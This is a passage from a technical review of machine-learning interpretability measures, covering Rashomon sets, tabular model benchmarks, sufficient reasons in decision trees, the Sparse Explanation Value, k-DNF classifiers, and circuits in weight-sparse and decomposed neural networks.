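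Faster searches may already exist. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) found that, in every dataset it examined, some near-optimal trees become more like greedily built ones towards the leaves. An algorithm can therefore search carefully near the top and choose the lower splits greedily. This may work less well with a cap on disparity, because disparity depends on the predictions of all the leaves together.

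Decision complexity helps order the models in the charts but isn't used to calculate the 4.2 points, which are a difference between two accuracies. Jo and colleagues also set no count above which a model is complex. They could have reported the accuracy gained per tenfold increase in decision complexity. The COMPAS network has 100 times the count of the depth-2 tree and gains 3 points, or 1.5 per tenfold increase. The German forest has about 2,600 times the count and gains 6 points, or about 1.8 per tenfold increase. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, but a figure like this would at least take decision complexity into account.

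### When a restriction costs accuracy

Limiting the choice of models does not always reduce accuracy. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, explain why without defining interpretability. They assume only that someone has marked certain models in a large class as interpretable, for example all trees with at most 15 nodes, and that training must choose one of these. A trained model's error rate then has two parts:

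error = approximation error + estimation error

The approximation error is the error rate of the best model in the class. The estimation error is the extra error from choosing a worse model because the training data are limited. Restricting the class can never lower the approximation error, and may raise it by excluding the best model. But it often lowers the estimation error, because a smaller class contains fewer models that fit the training data by luck.

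Suppose the best model of any size would misjudge 10% of the lender's applicants, and the best small tree 13%. With few past cases to learn from, estimation error adds 8 percentage points when models of any size are allowed and 2 when only small trees are. The error rates are then 18% and 15%, so the restriction to small trees improves accuracy. With 100 times as many cases, the additions might shrink to 0.8 and 0.2 points. The error rates are then 10.8% and 13.2%, so the restriction raises the error rate by 2.4 points.

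These numbers follow the general bound that Dziugaite and colleagues use, in which the estimation error shrinks at least as fast as √(V/m), apart from a constant and a term for the chance that the bound fails. V is the VC dimension of the class, which is larger for more flexible classes, and m is the number of training cases. They add that if the large class can predict almost perfectly, its estimation error may shrink faster, in proportion to 1/m, which can cancel the smaller class's advantage.

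By this reasoning, small trees should compare best with large models when data are scarce. But of the two gaps that Jo and colleagues single out, the larger is on the smaller dataset. The gap is 6 points on German, which has 750 training cases, and 3 points on COMPAS, which has 4,629. This may be because averaging removes much of a random forest's estimation error despite its size. Each comparison also uses a different complex model, so the two are weak evidence against the theory.

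Requiring an interpretable rule can also increase computing time. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules with three alternatives, such as "repay if (A and B) or (C and D) or (E and F)". Finding a rule of this form that fits the data is believed to be infeasible when there are many features. The same rule can be written as eight requirements with three options each, starting with "(A or C or E) and (A or C or F)". An efficient algorithm can learn rules in this longer form, though it may need more data and the result is harder to read.

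### When an equally accurate simple model exists

A large class of models may contain many that are almost as accurate as the best one, and some of these may be simple. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (later retitled *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*), call all the almost-as-accurate models the Rashomon set. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class in this set.

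The larger the ratio, the more likely the set is to contain a simple model. Suppose a class has 100,000 models and 1% of them are nearly as good as the best. If the simple models were a random sample of the class, 526 of them would have about a 99.5% chance of including a good one. If only 0.1% of the class were good, a similar chance would require 5,156 simple models. Simple models are not really a random sample, and Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the example is artificial. They also prove a version for simple models spread throughout the class, provided that similar models have similar errors.

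Another of their theorems puts a figure on the possible loss. Suppose the simple class contains a model whose true error is within γ of that of the best complex model. Then, with 95% probability, the lowest training error in the simple class exceeds the complex model's true error by at most:

γ + √(ln 20 / 2n)

Here n is the number of training cases. The square root is 1.8 percentage points for COMPAS and 4.5 for German, so on a dataset as small as German the allowance for chance alone exceeds the 4.2-point loss in accuracy. Nobody can check in advance whether the simple class contains such a model, because true errors are unknown.

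Semenova and colleagues therefore looked for an indirect sign. They ran five standard algorithms, from logistic regression to random forests, on 38 datasets and estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling trees of depth 7. Where the ratio was largest, the algorithms' training results differed by at most about 5 percentage points, and the models also did well on new cases. Even the largest ratios were only about 10⁻³⁷ per cent of all such trees. They advise running several ordinary algorithms first and, if the results are similar, looking for a simple model that matches them.

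This is useful advice, but 5 points is a generous standard. The complex models and small trees that Jo and colleagues compared differ by 4.2 points on average, so by that standard they perform about equally well. A bank may still care a great deal about a gap of that size.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that anyone who suspects noise in a dataset can expect simpler models to perform well. On 19 datasets, it found that the Rashomon ratio fell as the trees or linear models became more complex. Whether a defendant will reoffend depends on many things that no file records, so a simple model should lose little accuracy on the COMPAS dataset.

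Rudin had already argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth. The theory supports her claim that the trade-off isn't necessary, but only comparisons on real data can show whether interpretable models usually lose no accuracy.

### The accuracy gap in 2025 and 2026

In recent comparisons on single problems, simpler models were about as accurate as more complex ones or slightly less accurate. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a fitted curve for each feature and can also include pairs of features. It scored 0.8430, and the best larger model scored 0.8440. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black-box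 model reached an AUC of 0.917 and a model made of smooth curves reached 0.900. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

Neither of the simpler models is as small as a seven-node tree. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the fitted shapes in explainable boosting machines are often too irregular for a practitioner to interpret or check. The proposed alternative gives each pair of features a simple bell-like shape. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard models that add up one curve per feature, and close in accuracy to models that don't restrict the shapes for pairs.

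Comparisons across many datasets show a clearer advantage for the newest large models. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) selected 51 datasets from 1,053 candidates and set up a public leaderboard with Elo ratings, as in chess. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000, and a 400-point lead means a method should win on about ten datasets for every one it loses. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the standings at the end of October 2026. The last column shows how much lower the best method's error was on average across the datasets.

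| Method | Elo | Best method's error lower by |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 17% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,254 | 21% |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 23% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 993 | 29% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 988 | 34% |

All the methods except Kumo-Tabular are tuned versions that combine several fitted models. A tabular foundation model is a large network already trained on many other tables. It takes the lender's past cases as input and predicts new ones without further training. Progress is fast, and by November a newer version of another foundation model, LimiX-2, had reached about 1,998, according to *Seldon TFM family* (2026).

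Elo ratings reflect how often a method wins, not by how much, so a method that is slightly better everywhere can have a huge lead. The last column gives a better idea of the size of the differences, but its errors are not shares of wrong predictions and cannot be converted into the percentage points that Jo and colleagues use. The leaderboard also includes no single small tree, and even its regressions average several fitted versions, so none of its entries shows how much accuracy a tree of 7 or 15 nodes would lose.

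In these ratings, a higher parameter count does not reliably improve accuracy. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores every training case but does no better than a regression. Random forests rank below explainable boosting machines. On the 98 classification datasets of BeyondArena, a newer collection that Cheng and colleagues also report, tuned forests rate only slightly higher than tuned regressions (962 against 949). Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking of interpretable methods for classification.

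Large models can also be bigger than they need to be. *Boosting Revisited* (2025) compared standard boosting methods with ones that readjust every tree's weight whenever they add a tree. With shallow or moderately deep trees, some of these methods were as accurate as the standard ones and used far fewer trees. The standard methods did better with deep trees.

Another option is to make a large model's last step easier to inspect. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) changes a foundation model so that each prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes, with weights a person can read. The changed model's accuracy on 55 datasets was 82.88%, within 0.2% of the original's, because it is hardly any smaller. A loan officer could see which past applicants counted most, but a large network would still determine the weights.

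Jo and colleagues tested neither boosted trees nor foundation models, so a small tree might lose more than 4.2 points against the best models of 2026. *TabTune* (2025) reports that foundation models are 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. But boosted trees did better on the Adult dataset in *Light-Weight Benchmarks Reveal the Hidden Hardware Cost of Zero-Shot Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), scoring 87.45% against 85.97% for an earlier foundation model limited to 10,000 training cases.

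A cap on disparity between groups could also reduce the foundation models' lead in accuracy. In *TabTune*, these models had statistical parity differences of about 0.28 to 0.30, so their rates of positive predictions differed between groups by nearly 30 percentage points. A lender with a limit of 0.10 would have to change the models before using them, which might make them less accurate.

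## Counting the features that settle a decision

A large model can make decisions that depend on only a few features. If a lender's model refuses everyone without a credit history, the missing history is enough to explain a refusal, whether the model has seven parameters or 70,000. Some researchers therefore measure interpretability by how few features are needed to determine or change a decision.

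Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, argue that people care about decisions made about themselves, so a short explanation of their own case matters more to them than a small model. They call the shortness of that explanation "decision sparsity", a name that *Falling Trees* uses for a different measure based on path length.

### Sufficient reasons

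A sufficient reason is a set of an input's feature values that fixes the prediction whatever the other features are, and that would no longer do so if any value were dropped. In *On Explaining Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) compared sufficient reasons with the paths in decision trees, which people often treat as ready-made explanations.

Their main example has the same form as the lender's two earlier rules, which approve applicants with a high income and low debt, or with no late payments and a steady job. Suppose the 13-node tree for these rules tests income first, and an applicant has a high income, high debt, no late payments and a steady job. The tree tests all four features before it reaches "repay" for her. But the second rule alone approves her, so having no late payments and a steady job is a sufficient reason, and her income and debt make no difference.

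A program can find this reason by checking what keeps her off each path that ends in "default":

| Path to "default" | Her values that rule it out |
|---|---|
| Low income, late payments | High income, no late payments |
| Low income, no late payments, no steady job | High income, steady job |
| High income, high debt, late payments | No late payments |
| High income, high debt, no late payments, no steady job | Steady job |

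The explanation must keep at least one value from every row. The last two rows have only one value each, so the explanation must keep both, and these two values also rule out the first two paths.

No smaller tree makes the same decisions, so the redundant tests are not a flaw in how the tree was built. Every test changes the decision for some applicant, unlike the trivial splits that McTavish and colleagues removed. If the lender adds more rules of the same kind, each with two new features, some path has to test all n features, even though two of them still settle the decision. The gap of n − 2 grows without limit.

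*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) proves that an even simpler rule has the same problem. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with at least one of ten warning signs. Whichever sign the tree tests first, a "yes" ends the path and a "no" leaves the same problem with nine signs. The tree has 21 nodes, and an applicant whose only warning sign is tested last goes through ten tests, although that sign alone settles the refusal. An approved applicant also goes through ten tests, but the only sufficient reason for the approval is all ten answers together. The number of features that settle a decision can therefore differ greatly between two people, even when the same model is used for both.

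One decision can also have several sufficient reasons of different lengths. In another example by Izza and colleagues, two feature values are enough to fix a prediction, but so is a different set of three, and neither set is sufficient if any value is removed. Their method drops unnecessary features one at a time, so it does not always find the shortest reason.

### Redundant tests in real trees

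Izza and colleagues used two programs to train trees on 80 public datasets. IAI searches for optimal trees, which the researchers limited to a depth of 6, and ITI grows trees step by step and then prunes them. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the IAI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees contained at least one feature that was unnecessary for the explanation. The table shows their results for versions of the three datasets that Jo and colleagues used.

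| Dataset | IAI nodes | IAI paths with redundancy | ITI nodes | ITI paths with redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 77 | 17% | 183 | 66% |
| Adult | 83 | 33% | 509 | 75% |
| German | 25 | 38% | 99 | 46% |

The redundant paths covered 20.1% of all possible inputs for IAI and 37.7% for ITI. These percentages weight every combination of feature values equally, so the share of real applicants who follow redundant paths may differ.

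The later paper by Izza and colleagues lists 24 trees from textbooks and research papers, all of which have at least one redundant path. Trees from algorithms that search for the smallest accurate tree also have redundant paths. One such tree for COMPAS has only nine nodes, but three of its five paths contain a redundant feature. Deep trees have the most redundancy. In one of them, a path of length 40 could be reduced to five or six features, partly because deep trees often test the same feature several times.

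Izza and colleagues overstate the case against small trees when they conclude that people should not regard decision trees as interpretable, if interpretability means short explanations. On the redundant paths of the IAI tree for the German dataset, an average of 29% of the conditions were unnecessary, which is fewer than two out of at most six. A loan officer can read such a path without much trouble. The stronger objection is that the extra conditions can mislead, since an applicant may think her debt or income affected the decision when neither did.

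### Counting distinct features on a path

A simpler measure, which requires no search for sufficient reasons, is the number of distinct features tested on the path to a leaf. Souza, Cicalese and colleagues (2022) call this the leaf's explanation size in *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules*. A path that tests income three times and debt once has a length of 4 but an explanation size of 2. Repeated tests of one feature count once because they combine into a single range, such as an income between $30,000 and $50,000.

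Even very large trees can look simple by this measure. Jo and colleagues' CART tree for COMPAS has 779 nodes, but no path in it can have an explanation size above 6, because the data has only 6 features. Explanation size is also never smaller than the shortest sufficient reason, since the features on a path are always enough to fix the prediction. For the applicant with high income and high debt, the explanation size is 4, while the shortest sufficient reason has 2 features.

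Using few features might seem to require many tests of each. Souza and colleagues prove that the cost in depth is limited. For n training cases, there is always a tree that classifies them all correctly, has the smallest possible maximum explanation size, and satisfies:

depth ≤ 2 × (smallest possible depth) + log₂ n

With 1,000 cases, the logarithm is about 10. If the shallowest correct tree has depth 8, some tree with the smallest explanation size has depth at most 26. The proof starts with a tree whose tests split on every value of a feature at once, so no path tests the same feature twice. It then replaces each test with a series of ordinary threshold tests on the same feature, which adds depth but no new features. A similar result holds for averages.

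This construction isn't practical because it starts from an optimal tree, which nobody can find quickly. Souza and colleagues therefore designed a faster algorithm, SER-DT, which guarantees a depth and an explanation size within a factor of order log n of the best possible. In their experiments, they also slightly favored features already on the path by multiplying the impurity scores of tests on those features by 0.97. Lower scores are better, so the algorithm reuses a feature unless a new one is clearly more useful.

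On 20 datasets, with all trees limited to a depth of 6, SER-DT's average explanation size was 2.93, compared with 3.97 for CART. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 82.3% and 82.2%. The largest improvement was on a dataset of credit card defaults, where SER-DT needed 1.45 features on average and CART 4.29, with nearly equal accuracy. On handwritten letters, SER-DT needed 3.34 features and CART 5.50, but SER-DT's accuracy was three percentage points lower. Souza and colleagues chose the factor of 0.97 using test accuracy on the same 20 datasets, so the comparison may slightly favour their method.

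### The Sparse Explanation Value

Explanation size applies only to trees. Sun and colleagues' Sparse Explanation Value (SEV) works for any two-class classifier. It is the smallest number of features that must be moved between an input and a reference point to flip the prediction. The reference point is a typical person, for example someone with the average value of each numerical feature and the most common value of every other feature. This person must receive the opposite prediction from the person whose decision is being explained.

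With p features, there are 2^p ways to combine the person's values with the reference values. Each combination is a corner of a hypercube, labelled by a string b of p digits. A 1 means that the feature has the person's value, and a 0 means that it has the reference value. Two corners are neighbours if they differ in one digit. If f(b) is 1 when the model gives the combination the same prediction as the person, and 0 otherwise, there are two versions of SEV:

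SEV+ = the smallest number of 1s in any b with f(b) = 1

SEV− = the smallest number of 0s in any b with f(b) = 0

SEV+ is the smallest number of reference values that must be replaced with the person's own values to produce the person's outcome. SEV− is the smallest number of the person's values that must be replaced with reference values to undo that outcome.

Sun and colleagues illustrate this with an applicant who rents, wants to borrow more than $10,000, and has a high school education. The reference person has a mortgage, wants to borrow $5,000 to $10,000, and has a bachelor's degree. The digits stand for housing, loan size and education, in that order.

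| Corner | Housing | Loan | Education | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 (reference) | Mortgage | $5,000–10,000 | Bachelor's | Low |
| 100 | Rent | $5,000–10,000 | Bachelor's | Low |
| 010 | Mortgage | Over $10,000 | Bachelor's | High |
| 001 | Mortgage | $5,000–10,000 | High school | Low |
| 110 | Rent | Over $10,000 | Bachelor's | High |
| 101 | Rent | $5,000–10,000 | High school | High |
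| 011 | Mortgage | Over $10,000 | High school | High |
| 111 (applicant) | Rent | Over $10,000 | High school | High |

SEV+ is 1, because giving the reference person the larger loan is enough to make the risk high. SEV− is 2, because no single change lowers the applicant's risk, but a smaller loan together with either a mortgage or a degree does.

If these were the only possible values, the large loan would be a sufficient reason by itself, and so would renting combined with a high-school education. SEV− is 2 because the applicant has to change a feature in each. In general, SEV+ is never larger than the size of the shortest sufficient reason, but it can be smaller. A sufficient reason has to guarantee the outcome for all values of the other features, whereas SEV+ only requires the outcome when the others have their reference values.

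### Low values in large models

Sun and colleagues trained four standard models on the German credit data without trying to reduce SEV. The boosted model had 200 trees, each with a depth of at most 3, and the neural network had two layers of 128 units. The middle column below shows the models' scores under Jo and colleagues' counting rules. The regressions score 59 because giving each category its own column turns the 20 features into 59 columns.

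| Model (German) | Decision complexity | SEV+ | SEV− |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, lasso penalty | 59 | 1.00 | 1.29 |
| Logistic regression, squared penalty | 59 | 1.00 | 1.74 |
| Boosted trees | at most 3,000 | 1.10 | 1.58 |
| Neural network | 24,064 | 1.04 | 1.58 |

The boosted trees could use all 20 features, but replacing an average of only 1.10 of the reference person's values with an applicant's was enough to change the prediction from low risk to high. In the other direction, replacing an average of 1.58 of the applicant's values with reference values changed the prediction from high risk to low. The neural network has roughly 400 times the decision complexity of the regressions, but its SEV− is between theirs.

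Some values are higher. On FICO's dataset of home-equity loans, boosted trees had an average SEV− of about 4. On Adult, the neural network's SEV+ was 2.97.

Sun and colleagues also showed that a model can have the lowest possible SEV+ even if none of its coefficients are zero. On Adult, a regression with no zero coefficients, trained specifically to lower SEV+, reached 1.00, while a lasso regression with 88% of its coefficients at zero had an SEV+ of 1.95. The paper's appendix gives 1.10 instead of 1.00, which is still well below the lasso. Sparsity did help in ordinary training, where a regression with almost no zeros scored 2.30, worse than the lasso.

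The special training adds a term to the usual error measure. For each person with a positive prediction, it substitutes each of that person's feature values into the reference point, one at a time, and finds the highest predicted probability of the positive class. If this probability reaches the cut-off, one feature is enough, and raising the probability further doesn't improve the added term. Otherwise, training pushes the probability up. Accuracy on Adult stayed at about 85%.

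This training can lower SEV+ without making the model's reasoning any simpler. For a linear model with coefficients β₁ to β_p, all different from zero, Sun and colleagues prove that the volume of inputs with an SEV+ of 2 or more is proportional to:

|s/β₁| × |s/β₂| × … × |s/β_p|

Here s is the reference person's score, measured from the cut-off. The volume shrinks as s approaches zero, so moving the reference person closer to a refusal is one way to reduce SEV+. Suppose the reference person's score for "default" is −1, an applicant's debt adds 0.7, and her late payments add 0.6. Her total is 0.3, so the lender refuses her, and explaining the refusal takes both features. If retraining raised the reference score to −0.5, either feature would be enough. Sun and colleagues penalise models that put the reference person on the wrong side of the cut-off, but with the margin they suggest, a reference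 person with a predicted default probability of 0.45 would avoid the penalty.

### Choosing the reference

A reference point helps keep explanations sensible. Many other methods look for any small change to the input that flips the prediction, whether or not it moves toward a reference. Sun and colleagues compared SEV− with one of these methods, DiCE, on boosted trees trained on COMPAS. For a 23-year-old man predicted to reoffend, DiCE's explanation was that he would have been predicted not to reoffend if he had committed five juvenile crimes instead of one. SEV− lowered his number of prior crimes from two to one, which makes more sense.

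But a single reference can be far from the person being assessed. In *Improving Decision Sparsity*, Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024) describe a 21-year-old who would get a loan if his credit history were 15 years long instead of three. Only one feature changes, so SEV− is 1, but he would have needed credit at age six. They point out that SEV− tends to be small when the reference is distant. A researcher could therefore make a model look more interpretable by choosing a more distant reference.

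The paper proposes three alternatives. The first groups the people with the opposite prediction into clusters and uses the centre of the nearest cluster as the reference. The second shifts the reference slightly in whichever direction makes the prediction easier to flip. The third works only for decision trees and treats every leaf with the opposite prediction as a possible reference. For one FICO applicant, the number of changed features depended on the method:

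| Reference | Features changed | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Single average | 3 | External risk estimate, satisfactory accounts, revolving debt |
| Nearest cluster | 3 | The same three, with different targets |
| Shifted average | 2 | External risk estimate, revolving debt |
| Tree leaf | 1 | Share of accounts never overdue, from 90% to 100% |

The last row probably describes a different model, since the method requires a tree. In the other rows, this person's count is still two or three.

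Using clusters brought the references closer, as intended, and sometimes lowered SEV− on COMPAS, German and a diabetes dataset. The explanations also tended to resemble real people with the opposite prediction more closely, particularly on Adult, German and the diabetes data.

The tree version has a different weakness in that it hardly distinguishes between trees, so it would be of little help to a lender choosing between a small tree and a large one. Sun and colleagues prove that its value is 1 whenever a person's leaf shares its last test with another leaf, provided the tree has no trivial splits. The two leaves must then predict different classes, so changing one feature is enough. This holds whether the tree has five nodes or 5,101. When the researchers searched the near-best small trees for each dataset, they found trees with an average of exactly 1.00.

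### Short explanations for every decision

Explanations can be short on average even when a few people's decisions have no short explanation. Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025), in *Interpretable DNFs*, therefore call a classifier interpretable only if every decision has a sufficient reason of at most k features, for some small k. Their main results are for yes-or-no features.

They show that a classifier meets this condition exactly when both its "yes" decisions and its "no" decisions can be written as a k-DNF. DNF stands for disjunctive normal form, a list of alternatives joined by "or". In a k-DNF, each alternative combines at most k feature values with "and". The lender's two rules are already a 2-DNF for approvals. A refused applicant must fail both rules, which can happen in four ways:

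- low income and late payments
- low income and no steady job
- high debt and late payments
- high debt and no steady job

This is also a 2-DNF, so k is 2, even though any tree for these rules needs a depth of 4. For the rule about ten warning signs, k is 10 because approvals require all ten answers.

The measure can also differ greatly from tree size and the number of coefficients. For the earlier rule that an applicant must meet at least five of nine criteria, k is 5, because five met criteria are enough to explain any approval and five unmet criteria are enough to explain any refusal. A scoring system for the same rule has nine coefficients, and a tree has at least 503 nodes.

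Fixing a decision can require more features than flipping it. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a classifier that predicts "yes" if an even number of features are "yes". Changing any one feature flips the decision, but all n features are needed to fix it. Counting the changes needed to flip the decision would give 1 for every input, even though nobody could predict the decision without knowing every feature.

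If every decision has a sufficient reason of at most k features, then changing at most k features can flip any decision. For example, a refused applicant would be approved if given the values in any approved applicant's sufficient reason, because those values guarantee approval whatever the other features are.

Short sufficient reasons also limit the size of the model. Cooper and colleagues prove that if every decision has a reason of at most k features, a k-DNF with at most k^k alternatives can express all the approvals, however many features the data contain. Every alternative for approval must contradict every alternative for refusal, or some applicant could satisfy both. Any one alternative for refusal has at most k values, and each alternative for approval contradicts at least one of them, so at least 1/k of the alternatives for approval must share the same opposing value. Fixing that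 value and repeating the argument up to k times leaves at least 1/k^k of the alternatives for approval, all agreeing on k values. An alternative has at most k values, so only one can remain, which means there were at most k^k to begin with.

For k = 2 the limit is 4 alternatives, and for k = 3 it is 27. A lender that could explain every decision with two features could therefore replace its model, however large, with a short list of rules. At k = 5 the limit is already 3,125, which is too high to be useful. The low SEV averages for boosted trees do not imply such a limit, because they depend on a reference point and cover only people who received one of the two predictions.

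Cooper and colleagues also developed an algorithm that learns a restricted kind of k-DNF, and compared it with CART trees of depth k on 11 datasets. Accuracy was similar overall. On COMPAS with k = 3, the k-DNF for one class had an accuracy of 65.87% with an average of 2.6 alternatives, and the trees had 65.90% with eight leaves. This comparison makes the k-DNF look smaller than it should, because its alternatives describe only one class while the leaves cover both. Trees did much better on some problems, such as predicting the outcome of tic-tac-toe games with k = 6, where they reached 92% and the k-DNFs stayed below 80%.

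### The applicant and the auditor

For someone refused a loan, the number of features that settled the decision is more useful than the number of parameters in the model. Jo and colleagues' forest has a decision complexity of 273,861 on the Adult dataset, but knowing this would not help the applicant decide what to do next.

Even so, she may be unable to act on a short explanation, because it may rest on her age. Sun and colleagues offer a restricted version of SEV− that leaves such features unchanged. On COMPAS, with age and sex excluded, 34% of the people a linear model predicted to reoffend had no explanation, because no combination of changes to the other features could flip the prediction. Special training reduced this share to about 3% and the average number of changed features from 3.20 to 1.28. It also reduced accuracy from 68% to 65%, a loss about as large as those Jo and colleagues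 measured when they replaced complex models with small trees.

The model can still use age when the explanations exclude it, so the restricted version may hide a model's biases, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. An applicant might learn that she needs to reduce her debt without learning that a younger person with the same debt would have to reduce it further. Features can also affect one another, so the combination on the hypercube might be one she could never reach, for example if paying off her debt used up her savings.

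For an auditor, a short explanation has the same weakness as a single path through a tree, because it doesn't show how the model treats everyone else. "Large loan" may fully explain one refusal, but it gives no threshold for other applicants and doesn't show how the model weighs a large loan against a high income. The auditor would also have to trust the program that found the explanation, because verifying a sufficient reason means checking that no combination of the other features would change the decision. A person can do that by eye for a tree of seven nodes, but a forest requires a computer search, which is very slow for some kinds of model.

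## How many weights a neural network needs for one input

A decision can depend on only a few of a case's features, and a neural network's decision can also depend on only some of its weights. Jo and colleagues count every connection in a network, but in many networks some of the hidden units are inactive for each input.

They do this with an activation function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Suppose the lender trains a new network that uses only income and debt. It has three ReLU hidden units and, for simplicity, no biases, so it has 2 × 3 + 3 = 9 connections. An applicant has an income of 4 and a debt of 3:

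| Hidden unit | Weighted sum | After ReLU | Outgoing weight | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | −1 × 4 + 1 × 3 = −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 | 1.4 | −1 | −1.4 |

The score is 1.1, which is positive, so the network predicts "repay". Unit 2 is off, so the score would be the same whether its outgoing weight were −2 or 2,000. A person working by hand could skip multiplying by that weight, but not the two multiplications before it, because they need unit 2's sum to know that it is off.

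The number of weights therefore depends on what "needs" means. Calculating the score by hand uses eight weights, while a computer that also multiplies by zero uses all nine. Only six are effective, meaning that they contribute to the score. Deleting unit 2 and its three connections still gives 1.1. For an applicant with an income of 2 and a debt of 5, unit 1 is off instead, and a different six weights are effective. With an income of 4 and a debt of 5, all three units are on and all nine weights are effective.

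A tree saves its reader more work than this. Each test shows which branch to ignore before the reader has looked at it, whereas someone working through a network has to do most of a unit's arithmetic to find out whether the unit can be ignored. If half of the 100 hidden units in Jo and colleagues' COMPAS network were off for some defendant, only 350 of the 700 weights would be effective, but a person could skip only the 50 outgoing weights of those units and would still have to do the arithmetic for the other 650. The published 700 would then be close to the right figure even if the definition of decision complexity means a per-prediction count.

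Effective weights matter more in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs. If a small part of a network is enough for a given input or task, people may be able to study that part by itself. Researchers in this field want to explain networks rather than rank classes of models, and their papers do not use the term "decision complexity". Goodfire, a company that develops one of the main methods, describes its goal as "causal explanations of how models implement their capabilities".

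### Training a network with few weights

One approach is to train a network in which most weights are zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) does this with transformers, the kind of network behind language models. The models predict the next token (a word, a symbol or a piece of a word) in Python code. Training minimises the usual prediction error, but after every step the algorithm keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The number of weights it keeps falls gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero.

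The researchers then looked for the weights that each of 20 simple tasks needs. In one task, the model has to close a piece of text with the same quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. A pruning algorithm switches off nodes, such as individual neurons, to search for the smallest set of nodes that still does the task well. A node that is off gives the same average value for every input. The remaining nodes and the non-zero weights between them form a circuit.

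Circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary "dense" models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine weights. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head, which moves information between tokens, then copies the type of mark to the end of the text. These parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them.

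Nine is the number of effective weights for a whole task rather than for one input, and it excludes the constants that the switched-off nodes still supply.

A circuit for closing brackets gives better evidence that the researchers understood what they had found. The model has to end a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is nested inside another. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and produces two brackets if the average is high. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did start closing long nested lists with too few brackets. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

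Gao and colleagues chose tasks to interpret that seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day of work. The bracket circuit is also less tidy than its description. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the description have another 1,217. They call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability".

The other main limit is computation, because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as dense models of the same ability. According to the November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside*, keeping such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights is still difficult.

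### When a circuit is too small

A search for the smallest circuit can find one that gives the right answer for the wrong reason. Suppose the lender only requires that the first applicant's prediction stay "repay". Two weights are then enough: the one from income to unit 1 and that unit's outgoing weight. They give an output of 1 × 4 × 1 = 4, which is positive. But this circuit ignores debt and would approve anyone with an income.

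Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found the same problem in language models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than dense ones. But pruning also produced a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she".

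In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". Drori pruned the model using only sentences about a man and a woman, so a circuit could succeed by picking the pronoun that didn't match the second name. When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the correct word an average probability of 81%, but many of the pruned circuits gave it almost zero probability.

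Drori blames the pruning and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. Part of the problem may also be that Drori, unlike Gao and colleagues, set switched-off nodes to zero instead of their average, because this gave smaller circuits. Using averages might have been more faithful, but the "he" or "she" circuit would have had about 100 nodes instead of 10. Because the count can change tenfold with the method of deletion, it is a poor measure of how much of the network a task needs.

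### Splitting a trained network into components

Parameter decomposition works on networks that already exist. It leaves the network unchanged and writes its weights W as a sum of components:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. Its training has three aims: the components should add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be simple, which roughly means that it does few independent things in few layers. To limit the number needed per input, the method estimates how much each component affects the output, keeps only the top few, and trains those to reproduce the network's output by themselves.

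Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose parts they believed they knew. One network squeezes five features into two numbers and then reconstructs them, using a matrix with two rows and five columns. When only one feature is present, only the two weights in its column matter, out of ten. The method recovered all five columns, though about a tenth too small. Another network computes 100 functions with 50 hidden units, so the functions must share units. The method still found a component for each function.

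The method has two serious limits. Each component takes up as much memory as the whole network, and the user must choose in advance how many components to keep active, though nobody would know the right number for a real network.

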